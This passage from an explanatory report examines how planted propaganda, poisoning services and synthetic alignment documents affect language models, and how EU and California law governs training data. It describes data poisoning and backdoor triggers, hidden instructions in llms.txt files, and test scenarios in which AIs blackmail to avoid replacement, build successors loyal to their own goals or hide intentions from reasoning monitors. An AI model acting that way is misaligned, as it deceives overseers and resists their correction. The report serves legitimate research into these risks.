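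Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which is the opposite of what the data void explanation predicts. A simpler explanation is that a search in Russian mostly returns pages in Russian, and the Russian state publishes a lot of them. Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election showed a similar pattern, with 20.9% citing hostile sources.

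The rate did not rise before the Latvian election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. The flat trend makes a last-minute campaign unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against interference by a network like Pravda, which publishes around 10,000 articles a day all year.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports a more direct test of retrieval, in which models drew on different countries' state media when answering questions about territorial disputes. Models' answers to such questions often vary by language, and state media aimed at foreign readers made the differences especially large.

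To test the worst case, GDI based its questions on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover, and asked them of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral's answers to eight identical requests ranged from saying it had found no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Claude referred to a report from 19 July, so its answer again came from retrieval.

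### Why the rates range from 4% to 71%

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims spread by Pravda, each asked in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even if flagged as doubtful | 70% and 71% |
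| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6%, by language |

The choice of questions alone can produce very different results. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, the ten prompts on obscure details led to 320 answers, of which 10.6% linked to Pravda. The three on well-known claims led to 96 answers, none with a Pravda link. The overall rate is a weighted average:

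(10/13) × 10.6% + (3/13) × 0% ≈ 8.2%

The same chatbots on the same day would have scored 10.6% on the obscure prompts alone and zero on the well-known claims alone. GDI chose its prompts entirely for gaps in coverage, so its 70% figure describes how chatbots handle those gaps and does not estimate how often they mislead people.

How answers are scored matters as much. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, far below 70%.

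Audits that count citations are also more likely to flag answers with many links, since each link is another chance to include a bad one. If 5% of links lead to state media and each link is independent, the chance of at least one among k links is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 14% for three links and 54% for fifteen. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about three conflicts, but every prompt ended with "Cite your sources." The study also counted Al Jazeera, which appeared 52% of the time by FDD's own figures. An auditor who classified Al Jazeera differently could have reported a much lower number.

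Source lists can also miss propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the pages that supported Russian narratives, because mainstream sites also carried those narratives. GDI found a similar limit when it tested an exclusion list. Blocking 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers that drew on them from 30 of 34 to one, but did not clearly change how many answers agreed with the false claim.

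### Looking for Pravda in training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The network gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, while many reputable publishers block them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that link to Pravda sites. These links may also have raised the sites' priority in the crawl.

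Common Crawl held only 37 pages from Pravda's main English domain four months before NewsGuard's audit, which is a further reason to doubt that the chatbots had learned their answers from Pravda. However, the network has other domains, and large developers run their own crawlers.

Much higher counts exist, but they are probably wrong. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents and reported nearly two million from Pravda-related domains in 2024 alone. The paper's counts start in 2013, years before the network launched, according to NewsGuard, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known, legitimate newspapers called Pravda, which probably supplied many of the matches. That would also explain why the match rate was higher in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron corpus than in the low-quality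 part. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

DFRLab then tested a trained model, the base version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. It gave the model the opening sentences of various articles and checked whether the model continued them correctly. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to use older material.

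The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article repeated the false story about US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had captured it at least 17 times that year. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, a covert Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

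Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that republishes state media, failed at an earlier step. The network's sites load article text with JavaScript, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked were empty.

DFRLab shows convincingly that Llama trained on the RT article. But RT is an openly state-run outlet with millions of readers, and nothing suggests that it wrote the article for AI models. DFRLab also did not report whether Llama asserts the biolabs story when asked about it.

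### Sabotage

Opponents of AI have been more open about their aims. Poison Fountain, the service that feeds crawlers faulty text and code, launched in January 2026 to damage the models that train on that material. According to Futurism, The Register's source claimed that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies.

Zhang and colleagues traced the output of such tools into Common Crawl. They found defects in 66.5% of the code samples, but 93.6% passed the public filtering pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming, almost the same rate as real code from GitHub (95.0%). Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of crawler-trap text that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

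The 564 documents that reached Common Crawl from publicly disclosed addresses can't be compared directly with the 250 that were enough for the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, and Krestnikov's results suggest that varied errors partly cancel out. Crawler traps mostly produce nonsense, which doesn't teach any particular claim. There is no published evidence that either Poison Fountain or crawler traps have changed a trained model.

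Few people seem to be seeding training data, at least on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 communities and identified 3,312 about actions against AI, of which only 151 concerned data poisoning. These counts are rough because the search missed many posts that described an action without naming a tool.

The saboteurs' best-known success came through search in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI answers falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traces the story partly to a Reddit group that invents news for AI models to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) puts the group's following at 46,000. DuckDuckGo's tool uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to summarise search results, so the false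 story only had to appear in those results.

### Commercial seeding

Marketers try to get chatbots to recommend their products, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Consultants sell Common Crawl audits, and marketers also take a strong interest in Reddit, which a Kantar executive told AdNews has an above-average influence on AI answers.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Despite the title, they can't have learned it in training, since no developer trains and releases a model in a day. The topic was also a data void, because nobody else had written about it.

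Site owners also publish files called llms.txt, which summarise a website for AI models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of them and found that plugins had generated two thirds. A few contained hidden instructions for models. Most llms.txt files may have no effect, because a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing firm Ahrefs found that nobody had ever requested 97% of the files. Common Crawl requested the files it analysed, so they are now in its archive, where developers can find them.

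The best evidence that a model has learned promotional text comes from DFRLab's test of Llama. Given a company's name, the model supplied the phone number and web address from a press release that a Glassbridge-linked PR firm had distributed. It also completed a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about an Iraq War documentary almost word for word. A large model can therefore memorise paid text, but neither example shows that this biased the model's answers towards the company or the broadcaster.

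### Grok and the plan to rewrite the corpus

Developers have far more power over a corpus than any of these outsiders. In June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He also asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training.

Rewriting training text is now common, as Nvidia's corpora show. Musk's plan was unusual because its stated purpose was to change the claims in the text.

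Grok did behave differently in the following weeks, but mostly for other reasons. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI blamed on changes to its instructions, not on the underlying model. Grok 4 came out the same week, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI responded to this retrieval behavior by changing the instructions again. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, with some articles adapted from Wikipedia.

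Grokipedia shows that xAI can rewrite reference text on a large scale. Outsiders cannot establish whether a Grok model has trained on a rewritten corpus, or what difference it made. They would need to compare the model with a version trained on the original text, and no such comparison appears to be public.

### Evidence of a changed frontier model

No public case shows that text deliberately seeded into pretraining data changed what a frontier model asserts. There is strong evidence that chatbots retrieve planted text, and Dougan and Poison Fountain have stated their intentions openly. Waight and colleagues have good evidence that Chinese state media influences commercial models, but the government wrote that text to persuade people, long before chatbots existed.

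The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because most Pravda pages entered Common Crawl after the training cutoffs of the models researchers have examined, and developers of closed models don't publish their own tests.

Researchers could now run a better test using planted false claims that first appeared in early 2025. With search turned off, they would ask two models about these claims and about similar ones that nobody has published. One model's training data would end in 2024, and the other's would run to 2026. If only the newer model accepted the planted claims more often than the unpublished ones, it probably learned them in training.

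Even then, Pravda might not be responsible, because it copies its stories from outlets such as RT that developers also crawl. Telling their effects apart would require training one model with Pravda's pages and another without them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open multilingual model that could serve as the second, because its developers already filter out the network's domains.

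## Training experiments on alignment: removing and adding documents before post-training

Researchers have also changed training text to see how it affects a model's alignment, which here means its tendency to act as its developers and users intend. For example, an aligned assistant that reads an email ordering its replacement lets the replacement go ahead, while a misaligned one might delete the email or blackmail the sender.

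The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that behave badly, from science fiction to research papers on deceptive models. Some researchers suspect that training on this text makes models behave badly too, an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. The name comes from *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) by Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes as TurnTrout.

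In the account by Marks and colleagues, a base model learns how to play an AI assistant partly from what its corpus says about AI. If the AIs in that corpus mostly lie to avoid being switched off, lying becomes a likely continuation. The Pangolin experiment showed that models can turn descriptions into behaviour, but the behaviour was answering in German, which is very different from resisting shutdown. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called the idea that models learn such misbehaviour from their corpus still "pretty hypothetical".

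### Four models with different text about AI

In January 2026, Tice and colleagues published the first controlled test. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, including a final mid-training stage of 50 billion. The models differed only in what their corpora contained about AI.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other pages. They trained the remaining two models on the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. An AI gives in to a temptation in one set of documents and resists it in the other. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction,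 and explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

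| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions, which supports Turner's idea. Adding bad examples raised them by only 6 points and made no difference on the textbook questions. Perhaps the web already has so many such stories that adding more has little effect on a model.

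Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had seen almost no AI in a high-stakes situation, so it had few examples to learn from, while the added documents often show an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it. But models trained with good examples scored slightly lower on general ability, by an average of 2 to 4 points across seven tests.

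### The model that trained on bad examples

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also used a system prompt to ask for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The baseline model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

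The model that had trained on bad examples ended up better aligned than the baseline, with or without the system prompt. If stories about misbehaving AI simply made models misbehave, it should have been the least aligned.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. Base models trained on more of these posts produced more toxic output but were also better at recognising toxic text.

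This matters because some methods for removing toxicity work on a model's internal activity. A network represents many concepts as directions in that activity, and it has more concepts than it has room for, so some directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap of a concept i with its nearest neighbour:

entanglement(i) = max over all j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the unit vector for concept i's direction. A value of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical language, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medical language, which damages its answers about medicine.

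In a toy network, the overlap for a rare kind of data fell as the researchers added more of that data. The Olmo results were consistent with this. When the researchers steered each model away from toxicity as it wrote, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on none. Too much 4chan text raised toxicity again, and the researchers do not recommend a 25% share.

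Tice and colleagues suggest that their model similarly had a clear representation of bad behaviour before post-training, which made the behaviour easier to target. This is plausible but untested, and the two studies differ a lot. The other study dealt with rude language rather than deception, and it steered the model's internal activity rather than using ordinary post-training. The benefit is also unreliable. When Tice and colleagues added bad examples only towards the end of base-model training, misaligned choices rose and stayed higher after post-training.

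### What two-option questions can show

The fall from 45% to 9% overstates what the good examples achieved, because the documents were based on the test questions. For each of the 2,671 article questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, and the trained model did just as well on those, so it had not simply memorised answers. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same concerns.

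Choosing the good option in a quiz is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The models were too small for realistic tasks. Each condition had only one training run because a run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

OpenAI tested the documents on a stronger model in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. It used three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the good examples, one on the same amount of bad examples, and one on neither. All three then learned to solve mathematics and coding problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

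On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared. In conversations, both copies that had trained on documents about AI did as well as the third copy or better, and the copy trained on bad examples scored higher than the one trained on good examples on one test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

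Anthropic reports much better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on stories about AIs acting admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. They tested a scenario where an AI learns that it will be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. Training on a large set of these stories and documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not mention blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

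Kutasov and colleagues also found some support for Turner's idea. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treats such prompts as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AIs from its corpus. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that safety training had mostly taught the model how "Claude" behaves.

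The two companies' results are compatible because their experiments differed. OpenAI used general fiction about AIs, followed by training unrelated to alignment. Anthropic used descriptions of the particular character it wanted, then trained the model to be harmless. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The documents may therefore do more to guide later training than to align a model by themselves.

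### Building a character throughout pretraining

If documents prepare a model for later training, introducing them earlier might prepare it better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) tested this. The team, led from the Swiss university EPFL, worried that values taught only after pretraining are shallow and that later training can erode them. They wrote a constitution for an assistant and had an open Qwen model write short comments on web pages in the assistant's voice, judging each page's content by the constitution's principles.

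They inserted these comments into about 10% of the documents in a sample of Dolma 3, including every document that a classifier had rated harmful and a similar amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in mid-training.

The early version followed the constitution better and chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas its training had not covered. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late version put learning and creativity first. On the dilemmas, the early version's lead grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. The late version was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts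 designed to get around a model's refusals.

This complicates the finding by Tice and colleagues that late additions work almost as well as early ones. After post-training, their model given good examples throughout base-model training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one given them only in the last 1%. Both figures exceed the 9% above, presumably because this comparison left out the system prompt. The two studies used different documents and tests, so timing may matter for some values and not others. Minder and colleagues also used models less than half the size and read the models' choices from probabilities instead of written answers.

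The early version led on the dilemmas only when the post-training conversations showed the same character, written by the same Qwen model from the same constitution. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the benefit disappeared. Someone who annotated a public corpus in this way could not count on passing its values to every model trained on it, because each developer would have to follow with matching post-training.

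### Documents about concern for animals

Outsiders are already writing documents of this kind for their own purposes. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), who wrote *Alignment midtraining for animals*, want AI models to take animal suffering seriously. They work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and private donors. They argue that future AI will strongly affect farmed and wild animals, and that developers have paid little attention to the subject. This neglect also makes animal suffering a convenient test case, because ordinary safety training is unlikely to interfere with the results.

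Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 3,000 documents from a template. The template contained the claim that ordinary assistant training leads an AI to empathise with non-human beings, attributed to "Recent Berkeley research". It also included a related claim, presented as confirmed by an institution drawn at random from a list of 50. Appeals to authority worked especially well. The aim is benevolent, but on the public web such documents would be disinformation about the institutions they name.

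A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the documents scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, while a copy trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. The first was trained on 5.12 million tokens and the second on 0.19 million, so the comparison is uneven. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote documents and graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own ideas and phrasing. This could help explain why its documents produced higher scores than those by Grok or Claude.

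The effect did not last. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the copy that had trained on documents scored 52.2% and the other 51.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may be the reason, since they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues began with base models. Although the documents never mentioned humans, they also made models more compassionate towards people, and this side effect survived later instruction training.

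### How far post-training can override the documents

A few thousand examples can also override a much larger set of documents when the two conflict. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then showed the models 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

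This worked as intended with a model of about 110 billion parameters and 190 million tokens of documents. Where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model took the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model took the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

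In conversation, the altered charter model endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A developer who tested it only by asking about its values would have missed the change.

The documents also helped little with two of the charter's seven clauses, which they covered but the example decisions did not. The large model applied those clauses 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents. Baines and colleagues warn that most of their results come from single training runs and that leading developers may have better methods.

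Other experiments show how much post-training can do alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model on 11 mixtures, with between 0% and 100% of the answers taken from one group, and calculated:

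agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If a model matches Democrats on 80 questions and Republicans on 20, its agreement with Democrats is 0.8. Copies of a Llama model ended up with scores from 0.00 to 0.99. The scores were typically more extreme than the training mixture, so a corpus in which 70% of the answers were Democratic would typically produce a score above 0.7. On questions not covered in training, the scores shifted in the same direction, but less.

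These October results show that post-training can give one base model almost any set of answers to familiar political questions. Every copy had the same pretraining, so the results don't show that pretraining is unimportant. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also varied only the later training in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution, which reliably strengthened that value but also changed others in ways that were hard to predict from the trained value's written description.

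Reports from developers support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training did not cover. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues lowered misbehaviour in three scenarios from 22% to about 1% by training a model on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advises someone on an ethical dilemma. Training on examples of assistants behaving well in nearly identical scenarios had lowered it only to 15%, so the reasoning in the conversations seems to matter.

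Post-training probably determines most of a model's behavior in the situations it directly covers, and pretraining text matters more elsewhere. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, whose post-training safety data dealt mainly with toxicity and dangerous requests, while their questions were about deception and power-seeking. That difference would explain why the good examples kept so much of their effect after post-training.

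### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering looks much stronger when used to keep a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a pretraining corpus. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can undo its safety training with further training, often in a few hundred steps.

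Their filter first searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. The stricter version deleted the rest. A gentler version passed flagged mid-training documents to a small classifier, which let harmless ones back in. This reduced the share of mid-training documents removed from 9% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

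The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did poorly on questions about sensitive biology, a safe substitute for questions about weapons, but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much of this training.

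Filtering has a major limitation, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds through a search. O'Brien and colleagues limited this by adding another safeguard after pretraining, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already have the material.

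Leading developers have adopted similar filters, though they publish few details. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o. That year, Anthropic researchers described experiments in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These measures are separate from any legal duty to screen a corpus. Kutasov and colleagues describe addressing stories about misbehaving AI by adding better ones, and don't mention removing the old ones. Anthropic has used the methods they describe to train every new Claude model since Opus 4.5.

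### Why a skill and a disposition need different methods

The two filtering experiments can be usefully compared because Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline. Both teams removed roughly a tenth of the same kind of corpus. The filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* lost most of its knowledge of the filtered subject, while Tice and colleagues' filtered model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time.

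A skill such as growing a dangerous virus depends on specific facts, which appear in a limited number of documents. A model that has never seen those facts can't easily work them out from the rest of the web. Removing some harmless biology papers by mistake also does little damage to a general-purpose model.

A disposition is a tendency to choose one available action over another. A model can learn how to lie from novels, court reports and history books, which are full of people who lie to protect themselves. Removing every story about a lying AI would leave those examples in place, and the model would still have to act in some way when a prompt cast it as an AI. Developers therefore have to add text that shows it what to do. They may also want the model to recognise deception so that it can avoid it, and filtering could make that harder.

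Dispositions are also easier than knowledge to change after pretraining. In the trading experiment, 164 examples reversed a preference, while in the filtering experiment 300 million tokens were not enough to restore the missing biology knowledge. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that a filter's effect on knowledge can persist after a model is released, while the effect of adding documents about good behaviour may not.

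Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. A model trained on detailed descriptions of this method might learn to hide its intentions, so Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out those descriptions even if developers keep most other writing about AI.

### Who has the strongest influence

These experiments indicate that a model's developer has most of the influence over its alignment. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens late in training, about 0.1% of all the text their models trained on, and this worked nearly as well as adding eleven times as much throughout training. A developer can generate that much text with existing models and insert it without anyone else's agreement. The developer also controls the post-training that determines whether the effect lasts.

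An outsider would find it much harder than a developer to add enough documents. The synthetic documents averaged about 740 tokens, so matching the 5.5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added throughout training would take about 7.5 million documents, or roughly two years of the Pravda network's output. If the share of the corpus matters rather than the number of tokens, an outsider would need about 80 million documents to make up 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Nobody has tested which estimate is closer to the number required. The documents would also have to survive filtering, and a developer could outweigh them with a far smaller set near the end of training.

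The makers of derived corpora could help everyone who uses their data by removing text about AI, but in Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering worked less well than adding good examples, which was about as effective on unfiltered text as on filtered text. Minder and colleagues provide the best argument for acting earlier, because the comments they added changed a model's values only when they were spread throughout the corpus. Even with such comments, a developer who used different post-training would lose most of the benefit.

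Alignment documents could become a shared resource. Tice and colleagues released theirs, and within about two months OpenAI had trained an experimental model on them. If many developers added the same collection to their mid-training, whoever wrote it would influence all of their models. The same would apply to a collection with a narrower purpose, such as the documents about animals.

Developers can also affect one another's models without sharing documents about values. Liu, Xu and colleagues used models with strong political preferences to write training text for smaller models, including some from other families. The text contained no opinion questions, but the smaller models still picked up the preferences. Nvidia and others already put large amounts of machine-written text into public corpora, so one company's post-training choices could give other developers' models values that those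 developers never chose.

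## Laws, standards and developers' practice: who governs the corpus now

Lawmakers in the EU and California wrote their rules on training data mainly with copyright and privacy in mind. Both require developers to describe their data but set no limits on the claims in it. China does set limits, and checks samples of a corpus against them. Elsewhere, private organisations make most decisions about what enters a corpus.

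### The EU's summary of training content

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty applies to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, including developers who give theirs away, and covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in.

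| Kind of data | What developers must disclose | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type | The names of smaller ones |
| Licensed text | Whether they have any licensing deals | The publishers and the amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
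| Pages from their own crawlers | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether they used it, and from which services | The amount |
| Machine-written text | Which models on the market wrote it, and general information about any others | The instructions and the amount |

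Developers also report the total amount of text, but only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both a student project and Olmo 3. Open Future criticises these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, because it had proposed exact figures for size and composition.

The form leaves out much of what someone studying a model's beliefs would need. Developers describe how they remove illegal content, but don't have to describe how they select text to make a model more capable. They can therefore omit a quality classifier like Dolma 3's and the proportions of the mix. It is also unclear how they should report pages that a model has rewritten. Text written by a model counts as synthetic, but using a model to "clean or enrich data" does not, and a developer could describe rewriting as cleaning.

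The list of domains covers only pages that developers crawled themselves or had crawled for them. Developers who use Common Crawl only name the dataset, so the 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found there would not appear in any summary. The 3% threshold is also high. A developer with 6 trillion tokens of public datasets need not name any dataset smaller than 180 billion tokens, which is 36,000 times the five million tokens Slocum and colleagues used to implant a false claim.

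MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers were unsure what the 10% rule covered. It seems to mean one domain name in ten, but someone might read it as the few domains that together supply a tenth of the text.

The largest developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They graded the five documents they found on up to 242 points each. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A file for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

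Many more summaries have appeared since then, and by early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one. Small companies and public projects got most of the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. These grades are stricter than the law because the lab scores optional fields as if they were compulsory. But the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, which the form requires. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they used, so nobody could work out which pages a model might have trained on.

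The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether a particular text was in the corpus.

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reports that requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of that month concerned their security practices. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the office is also investigating the summaries. No fine over a summary appears to be public so far.

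### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers offer to Californians and have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve items, such as who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them and whether any are synthetic. One item is how and why the developer cleaned or modified the data, which comes closer to covering filters than anything in the EU form.

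PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures described their data in broad terms and gave no details of particular datasets. The statute contains no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

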